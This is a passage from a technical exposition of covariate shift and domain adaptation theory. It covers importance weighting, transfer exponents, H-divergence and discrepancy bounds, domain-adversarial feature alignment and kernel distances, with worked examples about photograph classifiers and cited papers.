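The identity behind these ceilings also justifies the weights that Kanamori and Shimodaira used to correct their straight line. This method, *importance weighting*, makes the average weighted loss on source data equal to the average loss in deployment. For Q′, the dusk and night photographs get weight 0 and the day photographs get 1.43, so the weighted error is 0.7 × 1.43 × 2% = 2%, which matches the deployment error. For Q, the weighted error is only 5.8%, because the other 12 points come from snow and the source data has no snow photographs to weight. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, describe the same gap for a lender that knows which of its borrowers defaulted but has no such record for the applicants it rejected.

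Even with full coverage, weighting makes the estimate noisier, since a few examples with large weights can dominate the average. Cortes and colleagues show that the weights have mean 1 and variance d₂ − 1, where d₂ is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2. In the notation used here, d₂ = 1 + χ²(Q‖P). (They write P for the target and Q for the source, the reverse of the usage here.)

The *effective sample size* turns this into a number of examples. Suppose the losses are equally noisy whatever their weight. Then the weighted average of n examples is about as precise as a plain average of

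n / (1 + χ²(Q‖P))

deployment examples. For Q′ this is n/1.43 = 0.7n, which is right, since 70% of the training photographs show day and the rest count for nothing. Given an actual sample, the usual estimate is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

Cortes and colleagues turn the same quantity into a guarantee. Take a classifier chosen in advance, n labeled source examples and known weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

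target error ≤ weighted source error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ)/n).

With 10,000 photographs and δ = 5%, the two extra terms for Q′ add up to about 3 points, so the ceiling is about 5%. If the learner instead picks the classifier from a finite set, ln(1/δ) grows by the logarithm of the set's size. With a million candidates, the two terms add up to about 7 points. The largest weight M appears only in the term that shrinks like 1/n, so with enough data d₂ matters more than M.

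When the weights have no upper limit but d₂ is finite, Cortes and colleagues still obtain a guarantee, but its margin shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). They also prove a lower bound, which shows that a better proof cannot remove d₂ from the guarantee. If the weights vary enough and the set of models contains one that is always wrong, then with some fixed (though very small) probability, the weighted error of at least one model differs from its target error by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)).

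d₂ easily becomes infinite, even for normal distributions. If the source and target are both normal, the variance of the weights is finite only when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues take a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with the same mean and standard deviation 10. Among n source points, the most extreme lies about √(2 ln n) from the mean. Its weight is of order n^0.99, nearly as large as the expected sum of all n weights, so this one point decides which model the learner picks.

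They saw the effect in a two-dimensional simulation, where the learner had to choose a line touching the unit circle to separate points inside the circle from points outside it. Source and target were mixtures of two normal distributions with partly different centers. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, importance weighting learned quickly. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

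A common remedy is to cap the largest weights, which lowers the variance but biases the estimate. In the easier version of the simulation, capping made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, when it made the results worse. Cortes and colleagues sped up learning by sorting the weights into groups of similar size and giving every example its group's average weight. They expect capping to help more when the large weights come from errors in the density ratio, which a developer usually has to estimate from samples.

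Weighting training examples by the density ratio is not always necessary. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) studies kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function and penalizes complexity. If the density ratio has an upper limit, the unweighted method reaches the best possible error rate, up to a logarithmic factor, provided the developer sets the penalty to suit that limit. This does not require knowing the ratio at each input.

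### One example in a million

Suppose 1% of deployment photographs show the inside of a tunnel, compared with one in a million in training, and that the two distributions are otherwise alike. TV is 0.01 − 0.000001, or about 0.01. Tunnel photographs have a density ratio of 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000, and all other photographs have a ratio of 0.99. The average squared weight is

0.000001 × 10,000² + 0.99² ≈ 101,

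so the effective sample size is n/101, and 100 training examples are worth about one. KL(Q‖P) is only 0.08, since it averages the logarithm of the ratio and ln 10,000 is about 9.2.

TV and chi-square disagree because TV limits how much the error can rise if the model is deployed unchanged, while chi-square reflects how much data is needed to reweight the source to match deployment. Here the error can rise by at most 1 percentage point, even if the model gets every tunnel wrong. Reweighting, however, requires tunnels to supply 1% of the total weight, which is reliable only with several million training photographs.

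The usual estimate of effective sample size can miss the problem. A training set of 10,000 photographs has a 99% chance of containing no tunnel, in which case all the weights are equal and the estimate is 10,000. Otherwise, it almost always contains one tunnel photograph, which receives half of the total weight and lowers the estimate to about 4. A high estimate therefore gives little information about inputs missing from the sample.

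TV can also be large when the density ratio is bounded. If the camera in the running example works only at night, TV from P is 0.9, and the TV upper bound on target error is 94.4%. But the density ratio is never more than 1/0.1 = 10, so one training example in ten is still useful. With a million training photographs, the developer has 100,000 from the deployment distribution.

### Coverage in the neighborhood of an input

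The density ratio compares P and Q at single points, which is too strict if nearby inputs have similar labels. Suppose the corner pixel in the altered-pixel example can have any color in training. The exact shade that the new software sets still has probability zero in training, so TV is still 1 and the density ratio does not exist. But the training set contains many photographs whose corner pixel is almost that shade, and a learner can use them.

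Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, therefore compare the probabilities of small balls instead of points. The pair (P, Q) has *transfer exponent* γ if, for some constant C between 0 and 1,

P(ball of radius r around x) ≥ C × (r/Δ)^γ × Q(the same ball)

for essentially every deployment input x and every radius r, where Δ is the largest distance between two inputs. The exponent measures how quickly the source data thin out, relative to the deployment data, as one zooms in on a deployment input. Smaller is better:

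- γ is 0 if the density ratio has an upper limit.
- γ is the difference in dimension if deployment inputs fill a lower-dimensional part of the source's region. Fixing one pixel removes three color values, so γ is 3 in the example above.
- γ is infinite if some deployment inputs lie outside the support of P, as snow does.

Unlike TV, the transfer exponent γ is asymmetric. A model trained on photographs with every corner color can learn about the fixed shade, but γ is infinite in the reverse direction because photographs with only the fixed shade provide no data on the other colors.

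Kpotufe and Martinet convert γ into an exchange rate between source labels and deployment labels. Take inputs of dimension d, and suppose that the probability of a label changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. Then n source examples are worth about

n^((2 + d)/(2 + d + γ))

deployment examples, ignoring constants. In two dimensions, 10,000 source examples are worth 10,000 deployment examples if γ = 0, about 1,600 if γ = 1, and 100 if γ = 4. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which takes a vote among the closest training examples, achieves the resulting error rate. No method can improve on the rate for every problem with the same γ, even one that knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabeled deployment data may therefore help in particular cases, but do not improve the worst-case rate.

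The worst-covered deployment input determines γ, however rare it is. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, replace the worst case with an average. Their measure is

ρ_h(P,Q) = the average, over deployment inputs x, of 1/P(ball of radius h around x).

Each term is the expected number of source examples needed to get an example within h of x. Despite the name, a larger value means a harder shift.

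The measure ρ_h appears in the error of a simple method that predicts a number at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within distance h. If the true function changes at most in proportion to distance, the mean squared error has two parts. One is proportional to h², because examples farther away are less representative. The other is proportional to ρ_h/n, where n is the number of training examples, and it grows as h shrinks because fewer examples fall within distance h. If ρ_h grows like h^(−a) as h shrinks, the two parts balance at h = n^(−1/(2+a)), which gives an error of order n^(−2/(2+a)). Pathak and colleagues prove that no method can do better across all pairs of distributions with the same a. When the density ratio is at most b, the result amounts to replacing n with n/b.

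In their example of the improvement, deployment inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the source density is 2x, so source data become scarce near 0. The transfer exponent is 1 because of the point 0 alone, and it implies an error of order n^(−1/2). The averaged measure gives n^(−2/3) up to a logarithmic factor, which is the rate without shift, because few deployment inputs are close enough to 0 for the scarcity to matter.

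Both measures become infinite in cases where transfer can still work. In *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024) consider deployment distributions with heavier tails than the source, where extreme inputs are much more common in deployment. They measure the shift by the powers γ for which the integral of q(x)/p(x)^γ is finite, where p is the source density and q is the deployment density, so in their version a larger exponent means an easier shift. For exponential distributions in which deployment inputs are on average twice as large as source inputs, the integral is finite for any γ below ½. The error of a nearest-neighbor method that uses fewer neighbors where source data are sparse then shrinks almost like n^(−1/2). Their guarantee for the standard method, which uses a fixed number of neighbors, is close to n^(−1/3).

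*Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that allows for deployment inputs outside the support of P. Its example is Office-Home, a collection of images of objects in four styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. Models transfer between the styles even though the supports probably do not contain one another. The measure resembles that of Pathak and colleagues but replaces each deployment input with the best-covered input in its vicinity. The vicinity extends only as far as the most probable label is certain to stay the same. An unfamiliar snow photograph would count as covered if a well-represented dusk photograph were close enough and the label clear enough. The size of the vicinity depends on the true label probabilities, so a developer cannot compute the measure from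 unlabeled deployment data.

Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, treat deployment inputs that lie *near* a low-dimensional surface, not exactly on it. One person's handwritten digits within a large collection of images are their motivating case. Let D be the dimension of the source inputs, d that of the surface, and β the smoothness of the true function (roughly, how many derivatives it has). If the deployment inputs lie exactly on the surface, n source examples are worth about

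n^((2β + d)/(2β + D))

deployment examples. With β = 1 this is the formula of Kpotufe and Martinet with γ = D − d. For D = 10 and d = 2, a million source examples are worth about 100 deployment examples if β = 1 and about 370 if β = 2, so smoother functions make transfer easier.

The same rate holds as long as the deployment inputs stay close enough to the surface. In the case with β = 2, that means within about 0.37, again ignoring constants, in a cube with sides of length 2. Beyond that distance, the rate jumps to a different formula, in which the gain comes from how tightly the deployment data cluster. At a distance of 0.5, each deployment example counts as much as 0.5⁻⁸ = 256 source examples.

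These results hold for the hardest function of a given smoothness, and the exponent of the error rate depends on the dimension. For inputs that fill 100 dimensions and a function with β = 1, the error without shift is of order n^(−2/102), so halving it takes about 2⁵¹ times as much data. Neural networks learn from far fewer images than this rate would require. The theory is therefore more useful for showing which shifts are harder, and why, than for predicting a particular network's error.

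### Shifts that make the task easier

Coverage determines what a learner can find out about deployment inputs, but a shift can also move deployment toward the inputs that the model already handles best. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, work out exactly when this happens in simple models. In the simplest, the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the label is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the model is an ordinary least-squares fit to n training examples of dimension d. Its expected squared error in deployment, not counting noise in the new labels, is

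noise variance × d/(n − d − 1) × the average, over directions, of deployment variance / training variance.

The directions are the principal axes of the training data. The fit is most accurate along directions where the training inputs vary a lot, and errors along the other directions matter little if deployment inputs barely vary there.

Suppose that the training inputs have 300 dimensions, with variance 2 in 100 directions and variance ½ in the other 200. Here are two possible deployments with the same total variance:

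| Deployment | Variance in the 100 directions | Variance in the 200 directions | Error relative to no shift | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| More concentrated | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 45 |
| Evened out | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 40 |

The error falls by a third under the concentrated deployment and rises by half under the even one. KL ranks the two in the wrong order, and TV is above 0.999 for both, so it cannot rank them. Importance weighting would fail for the concentrated deployment, because 1 + χ² is about 10²⁸ and the effective sample size is practically zero. It is also unnecessary here because the linear model is correctly specified.

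Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the idea to random feature regression, a two-layer neural network that trains only its last layer. They call one shift easier than another if it puts relatively more of the deployment variance in the directions where the training data vary most, without raising the total. If training and deployment have the same total variance and the label noise is low, an easier shift never gives a higher error, whatever the width of the network. The ordering is partial. If a shift raises the variance in some directions where the training data vary a lot and some where they vary little, it may be neither easier nor harder than no shift, and its effect then depends on the model.

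## Distances limited to what a class of models can distinguish

Ben-David and colleagues object to total variation (TV) because it is hard to estimate and counts events that do not matter for the models in use. Both problems come from comparing every possible event, so a distance that compares fewer events can avoid them.

### The H-divergence

The idea comes from *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004), which is about detecting when a stream of data, such as strength measurements of factory parts, starts to follow a new distribution. The paper calls TV "overly sensitive" and gives the example of two distributions that differ only in how often they produce numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5. If one produces such numbers a tenth of the time and the other never does, TV is 0.1, though the two are the same for practical purposes.

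Their remedy is to let the user choose a collection A of events that matter. The *A-distance* is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event in A. Somebody who monitors pollution in a region might choose all circles or rectangles on the map. If the data are single numbers and A contains the events "x is below t" for every t, the A-distance is twice the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, a classic way to compare two samples.

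In classification, the natural events are the ones that the models themselves can pick out. A model with labels 0 and 1 picks out the set of inputs that it labels 1. The *H-divergence* of the hypothesis class H is therefore

d_H(P,Q) = 2 × the largest |P(h = 1) − Q(h = 1)| over all models h in H.

The definition of d_H includes a factor of two, which some authors drop, so half of d_H is the number to compare with TV. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that the richness of H controls what the distance can detect. If H contains only the two models that each give every input the same answer, the distance is always zero. If H contains every possible classifier, half of d_H is TV.

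Suppose the models in H can distinguish only bright photographs (day or snow) from dark ones (dusk or night). Bright photographs have probability 0.7 under P and 0.6 under Q, so half of d_H is 0.1, while TV is 0.3. The class misses most of the shift because it cannot distinguish day from snow. For the daytime-only deployment Q′, the share of bright photographs rises from 0.7 to 1, and half of d_H is 0.3, the same as TV.

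The photograph classifier makes far more mistakes on snow photographs than on day photographs, so it uses more than brightness and does not belong to this class. The distance of 0.1 therefore does not limit how much its error can rise.

### Estimating it with a domain classifier

How many samples we need depends on the *VC dimension* of H, the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way. In the bright-or-dark class it is 2. One bright and one dark photograph can receive any combination of labels, but among three photographs two are equally bright and always receive the same label. Ben-David and colleagues adapt a result of Kifer and colleagues for a class with VC dimension v. Given m unlabeled inputs from each distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ,

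d_H(P,Q) ≤ d_H measured on the samples + 4 √((v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m).

With δ = 5%, the allowance for the bright-or-dark class is 0.19 with 10,000 photographs from each side and 0.02 with a million. The formula does not include the number of pixels or the number of possible images, which is the advantage over TV. The guarantee still requires a lot of data for a complex class. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, v is 1,601, and reducing the allowance to 0.1 takes about 47 million inputs from each side.

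The distance is also easy to turn into a learning problem. Suppose that for every model in H, the model with the opposite answers is in H too. Then

d_H measured on the samples = 2 (1 − 2 × error of the best domain classifier in H),

where the error is the average of the error rates on the two samples. It is the relation between TV and the best possible domain classifier, with the search confined to H. In the example, the best model in the class guesses "P" for bright photographs and "Q" for dark ones. It is wrong on 30% of the photographs from P and 60% of those from Q, an average of 45%, which gives 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2.

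Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, including linear ones. In practice, developers train a domain classifier in the usual way and put its error into the formula. The result is the *proxy A-distance*, which is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it is perfect. Measuring the error on the training inputs can make the proxy too large, because a flexible classifier can memorize which sample each input came from even when P and Q are identical. Measuring it on held-out inputs avoids this overestimate, but a poorly trained classifier still makes the proxy too small.

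Developers still use the proxy. *SIMSHIFT* (2025), a benchmark for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations, defines shifts of several difficulty levels. The paper computes a proxy A-distance from the test error of a domain classifier trained on the simulations' outputs. This distance increased with the difficulty of the shift in every problem tested.

### Events on which two models disagree

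The H-divergence limits how much the frequency of a model's answers can change. An error is something else, a disagreement between the answer and the label. To bound the error, Ben-David and colleagues use the events on which two models in H disagree with each other. They write HΔH for this collection, the *symmetric difference* of H with itself, and define

d_HΔH(P,Q) = 2 × the largest |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

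This distance can be larger than the H-divergence. Suppose that the kinds of photograph, from darkest to brightest, are night, dusk, day and snow, and that each model in H classifies photographs by whether they are brighter than some threshold. Among the events that a single model can pick out, "snow" changes most in probability between P and Q, by 0.2. But if one model's threshold is between dusk and day and another's is between day and snow, the two models disagree exactly on day photographs, whose share changes by 0.3. Half of d_HΔH is therefore 0.3, the same as TV.

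The bound needs one more quantity. Let h* be the model in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error. That sum is the *joint error*, λ. Theorem 2 of Ben-David and colleagues then follows for any model h in H:

1. If h is wrong on an input, either h* is wrong on it too or the two models disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the probability under Q that h and h* disagree.
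2. Both models are in H, so by definition of the distance the probability that they disagree is at most ½ d_HΔH higher under Q than under P.
3. The two models can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there. So the probability under P that they disagree is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives

target error ≤ source error + ½ d_HΔH(P,Q) + λ.

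Steps 1 and 3 both apply the triangle inequality for classification error. A version for finite samples adds an allowance like the one above, with 2v in place of v, because disagreements between two models form a richer class than the models.

The theorem does not assume covariate shift. If people label deployment inputs by a different rule, no single model does well on both distributions, and λ is large. Under covariate shift, the TV bound holds without λ, so Theorem 2 improves on it only when TV exceeds ½ d_HΔH by more than λ. The camera software that turns one corner pixel magenta is an example if no model in H uses that pixel, because TV is then 1, d_HΔH is zero, and the change does not affect λ.

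In a less favorable example, a car has to decide from a photograph whether to switch on its headlights. It needs them at dusk and at night but not by day. Its model belongs to the bright-or-dark class and switches them on in the dark, so its source error is zero. Whether the model is right in snow depends on whether the car needs headlights there, and the source data contain no snow. The table gives λ and half of each distance between P and Q for classes of increasing richness.

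| Models in the class | ½ d_H | ½ d_HΔH | λ if snow needs headlights | λ if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every photograph | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Bright or dark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Above or below a brightness level | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Any answer for each kind | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If snow needs headlights, the bright-or-dark class gives a ceiling of 10% + 20% = 30% on the model's target error, and the true error is 20%. If snow does not need them, the ceiling is 10% and the true error is zero. The TV ceiling is 30% in both cases. The smaller class shortens the distance, but in the first case λ offsets the entire reduction.

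### The review experiment

Ben-David and colleagues tested the approach by classifying Amazon product reviews as negative (one or two stars) or positive (four or five stars). The reviews covered five product types (apparel, books, DVDs, electronics, and kitchen and housewares), and apparel was always the target. Each type had 1,600 labeled reviews and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabeled ones. The classifiers were linear, and their inputs were the counts of the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs.

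The experiment concerned a developer who has many source labels and a few target labels. The developer trains on a weighted error, with weight α on the target error and 1 − α on the source error. Ben-David and colleagues prove that this weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d_HΔH + λ). A large α reduces the bias from the source data but makes the result depend more on the small, noisy target sample. The total divergence is the sum of ½ d_HΔH, its sampling allowance and λ. According to their bound, the developer should ignore the source data once the number of target labels exceeds v divided by the square of the total divergence. They chose v = 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715 to resemble the review data, which gives a threshold of about 3,130 labels.

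To estimate the distance, they trained a linear domain classifier on the unlabeled reviews. They then compared the resulting curves, which plot the bound against α, with the measured test error:

- More distant product types gave a higher error on apparel.
- With more target labels, the error fell and the best α rose.
- The α that minimized the approximate bound also gave a low test error in every case.
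- With enough target labels, training on those alone was best, however many source labels were available.

They acknowledge the experiment's limits. There was far too little data for the bound to give meaningful numbers, and for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They ignored λ because they judged it negligible. Words like "great" and "waste" mean much the same for all products, so one good classifier for all of them probably exists. They also left out the allowance for sampling error. The trained domain classifier gives a *lower* bound on d_H, which is at most d_HΔH, but a valid ceiling on target error requires an upper bound on d_HΔH. So the experiment supports using the distance to judge which source is better and how much to rely on it, though on at most four source-target pairs, all with apparel as the target.

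Ben-David and colleagues also give two bounds for several sources. One uses the distance from each source to the target, and the other uses the distance from a weighted mixture of the sources to the target. The second can be much tighter, since a mixture may resemble the target more closely than any single source does. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses a refined H-divergence for the related problem of learning to do well on a whole family of distributions after training on a few of them. A small number of training distributions is enough if a small set of distributions has a member close to each one in the family, and one is enough if all the distributions in the family are close together.

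### Discrepancy distance

Theorem 2 counts mistakes, so it does not cover a model that predicts a number. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace the probability that two models disagree with the average loss L of one measured against the other. Their *discrepancy distance* is

disc(P,Q) = the largest |E_P L(h′, h) − E_Q L(h′, h)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The discrepancy distance equals ½ d_HΔH when the loss L is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. It also works for absolute or squared differences between predictions. For bounded losses, it can be estimated from samples with an allowance for sampling error based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in H can match random labels on the actual sample. This allowance can therefore be smaller than one based on the VC dimension, which does not depend on the data.

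Two different distributions can have a discrepancy of zero, even for ordinary classes such as bounded linear functions. For example, with squared loss and linear models that have one numerical input and no intercept, the squared difference between two models' predictions is proportional to the square of the input, so the discrepancy depends only on the average squared input. This average is 1 both for an input that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and for a standard normal input, so the discrepancy between these two distributions is zero, although the TV between them is 1.

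Mansour and colleagues also rearrange the bound. Let h_P be the model in H with the lowest source error and h_Q the one with the lowest target error. For losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality (absolute error does, squared error doesn't), the target error of h is at most the sum of

- the target error of h_Q,
- the average loss between h and h_P on source inputs,
- the discrepancy, and
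- the average loss between h_P and h_Q on source inputs.

The new bound's advantage over Theorem 2 is clearest when H contains a single model, such as the photograph classifier. Both distances are then zero, because there is no other model to disagree with. The new bound equals the target error, 17.8%. Theorem 2 gives the source error plus λ, which counts the source error twice and comes to 4.4% + (4.4% + 17.8%) = 26.6%. A developer without deployment labels cannot compute either bound, because both include a target error.

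Mansour and colleagues also use the distance in training. They reweight the source examples to minimize their discrepancy from the deployment sample. Unlike importance weighting, this method does not use the density ratio, and it corrects only differences that models in H can detect.

### The joint error needs deployment labels

Developers usually leave λ out, and this is the weakest point of the approach. In the headlight example, a developer who left it out would compute an error ceiling of 10% for the bright-or-dark model, but the true error would be 20% if the car needs headlights in snow. The developer could not detect the mistake from any amount of source data or unlabeled deployment data. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.

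The usual defense is that λ is small if the labels follow the same rule in training and deployment. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. These models insert a layer into a trained network that translates its features into concepts people understand, such as "striped", and classify images from those concepts. Developers often learn the translation from a separate collection of images with concept labels, so covariate shift arises between that collection and the real task. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply Theorem 2 to the translation layer and treat λ as negligible because a concept means the same in both datasets.

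They tested this on synthetic images of colored and textured shapes, using four datasets that ranged from the task itself to abstract patterns. For each pair of datasets, they trained a domain classifier on the network's features and calculated the distance as 2(1 − 2 × the classifier's error). The correlation between this distance and the translation layer's error was above 0.9. A layer trained on the abstract patterns got about 98% of the concepts right on those patterns and 77% on the task.

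This is good evidence that the distance can track error when λ is small. But λ can be large even when the rule is unchanged, because H may not contain a model that follows the rule on both distributions. The class of straight lines that Kanamori and Shimodaira used contains no such model.

Zhao and colleagues give a bound without λ. They keep a distance based on disagreements within the class and add the labelling term from the first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, which is zero under covariate shift. However, the lemma behind their theorem compares two functions in H, so the bound replaces the assumption about λ with an assumption that H contains the labelling rule. If snow needs headlights, the true rule is not in the bright-or-dark class, and the bound would be 0% + 10% + 0% = 10%, which is below the true error of 20%.

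### Rich classes bring total variation back

λ is small when the class is rich enough to contain a model that does well on both training and deployment data, but the distance grows with the class. In the headlight table, the richest class has λ = 0 whatever the rule for snow is, and its ½ d_HΔH equals TV.

Modern neural networks are close to this extreme, since they can fit nearly any labelling of their training inputs. If such networks can tell source images from deployment images almost perfectly, two of them can agree on nearly all source images and disagree on nearly all deployment images. Half of d_HΔH is then close to 1, and the ceiling exceeds 100%. Developers commonly respond by holding the network's features fixed and considering only simple models on top of them, as Schmalwasser and colleagues do. The distance then depends on the features as much as on the data.

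A different remedy is to leave out models that nobody would deploy. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) measures the largest gap between source and target error over a chosen set of classifiers, using labels from both distributions. If the set includes every binary classifier, this measure is equivalent, up to a factor of four, to the TV between the joint distributions of inputs and labels. If the set includes only classifiers with nearly the lowest source error, the measure can be much smaller.

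In their example, 10% of source inputs are negative numbers labeled 1, and 90% are positive numbers labeled −1. In the target data, the shares are reversed. TV is 0.8, so the bound on target error is 81% for a classifier with a source error of 1%. But such a classifier can be wrong on at most a tenth of the negative numbers, so its target error is at most 9%. Zhang and colleagues' measure requires target labels, so it is a way to study transfer after the fact. A later measure, disagreement discrepancy, needs only unlabeled target inputs, and one of the two models it compares is always the one in use.

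### Training features to shrink the distance

If the bound contains a distance that depends on the features, a developer can try to train features that make that distance small. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, already suggested a model that explicitly minimizes the difference between the source and target distributions. The best-known such method is the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN). It trains a label predictor and a domain classifier on the same features, and adjusts the features so that the label predictor succeeds and the domain classifier fails. If training goes well, the source error is low and the proxy A-distance is close to zero.

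The third term of the bound, λ, can rise while the distance falls. Zhao and colleagues construct a case with source inputs spread evenly from −1 to 0 and deployment inputs from 1 to 2. A source input has the label 1 if it is above −½, and a deployment input has the label 1 if it is below 3/2. The rule "1 between −½ and 3/2" is always right, so λ is zero for a class that contains it. Now let the feature be x + 1 for negative inputs and x − 1 for positive ones. Both distributions become uniform from 0 to 1, so every distance between them is zero. But source inputs now have the label 1 in the upper half of that range and deployment inputs in the lower half. Any model that uses the feature is right about each value in exactly one of the two distributions, so its source and deployment errors add up to 100%. λ has therefore risen from 0 to 1, and any reduction in source error raises deployment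 error by the same amount.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves that, in general, restricting H to models that use only the features can never increase the distance or reduce λ, because those models are a subset of H. An example in the paper shows why a developer cannot notice the increase in λ. Each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in deployment. Each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both and predicts the source labels perfectly. A model that uses either coordinate can therefore minimize the training objective, but one that uses the second has a target error of zero, while one that uses the first is always wrong in deployment.

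Aligning features can also do harm when the mix of labels differs between training and deployment. If the features have the same distribution in both, then so do the model's answers. Suppose the car needs headlights in snow, which appears in 30% of photographs under P and 60% under Q. A model with aligned features switches the headlights on equally often under both, so its error rates on P and Q must add up to at least 30 points, although with unaligned features a single model could be right every time. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but in this example their bound is only about 3 points, which understates the problem.

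Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN on three collections of digit images in which the digits occur in different proportions: MNIST (handwritten digits), USPS and SVHN. In all four source-target pairs they plot, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not vary the proportions, so it cannot show that the difference in proportions caused the fall.

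Johansson and colleagues kept the source fixed as MNIST and removed more and more digits from the target. When the target was also MNIST, the source covered everything in the target and ordinary training should have been enough, yet DANN did steadily worse as digits were removed. When the target was MNIST-M, which overlays the digits on random photographs, DANN helped while few digits were missing but eventually did no better than training on source data alone. Retraining only the final classifier on target labels recovered nearly all the accuracy of a model trained fully on target data. The features had therefore kept the information about the digits, and the failure came from applying the source classifier to them.

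Aligned features can still be useful. MNIST-M images are in color and MNIST images are not, so their supports don't overlap and TV is 1. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier work nevertheless reached more than 80% accuracy on MNIST-M by using unlabeled target images, compared with more than 55% from source data alone and more than 95% with target labels. Aligning features works when matching the distributions also happens to match the classes, which can't be confirmed with unlabeled data.

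Johansson and colleagues conclude that requiring equal distributions is too strict when the source covers much of the deployment distribution. Their alternative penalizes a difference only where the source density is below a threshold and the deployment density is higher, and weights the source examples by the density ratio elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.05 in the photograph example, only snow counts as uncovered. The upper bound on the error on Q is then the weighted source error plus the share of snow, 5.8% + 20% = 25.8%, against 34.4% with TV. On Q′, where the source covers everything, the bound is 2%, which is the true error. These figures use the raw kinds of photograph. If the model works on learned features that merge different inputs, the bound gains another term for the lost information, and that term, like λ, can't be measured without deployment labels.

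## Distances that measure how far the data moved

If the camera's new software turns one corner pixel magenta in every deployment photograph, total variation (TV) is 1, the same as if every photograph were an X-ray. TV and the density ratio depend on how probable each input is under P and Q, but not on how similar inputs are to one another. A distance that accounts for similarity is small for the magenta pixel and large for the X-rays. Its value depends on how the developer chooses to measure the difference between two inputs.

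### Integral probability metrics

An *integral probability metric* is the largest gap between averages under P and under Q over a chosen set of functions. Let F be a set of functions that each assign a number to every input. Then

γ_F(P,Q) = the largest |E_P f − E_Q f| over all f in F.

The choice of F determines the distance:

- If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, γ_F is TV. The function with the largest gap is 1 on the inputs that have become more common and 0 elsewhere.
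- If F contains the models in a hypothesis class H, with answers 0 and 1, γ_F is half the H-divergence.
- If F contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between inputs, γ_F is the Wasserstein-1 distance.
- If F contains the functions that a kernel makes smooth, γ_F is the maximum mean discrepancy.

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proves that, apart from trivial cases, TV is the only f-divergence that is also an integral probability metric. Results about KL or chi-square therefore don't carry over to the Wasserstein distance. The paper's version of TV uses functions between −1 and 1, which doubles its value.

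Under covariate shift, a model's average loss on each input is the same function of the input in the source and target data. Its source and target errors are the averages of that function over P and Q, so if the function belongs to F, the errors differ by at most γ_F(P,Q). The TV bound is the special case where F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. A smaller F can give a smaller distance, but the developer has to know that the average-loss function belongs to it.

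### Maximum mean discrepancy

The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) uses a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/2σ²), is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart, more slowly for a larger width σ. Weighted sums of similarities to fixed points, with positive or negative weights, are smooth functions, and F contains those whose size and roughness stay below a limit.

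The function with the largest gap has an explicit formula, so there is no need to search for it. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that

MMD²(P,Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

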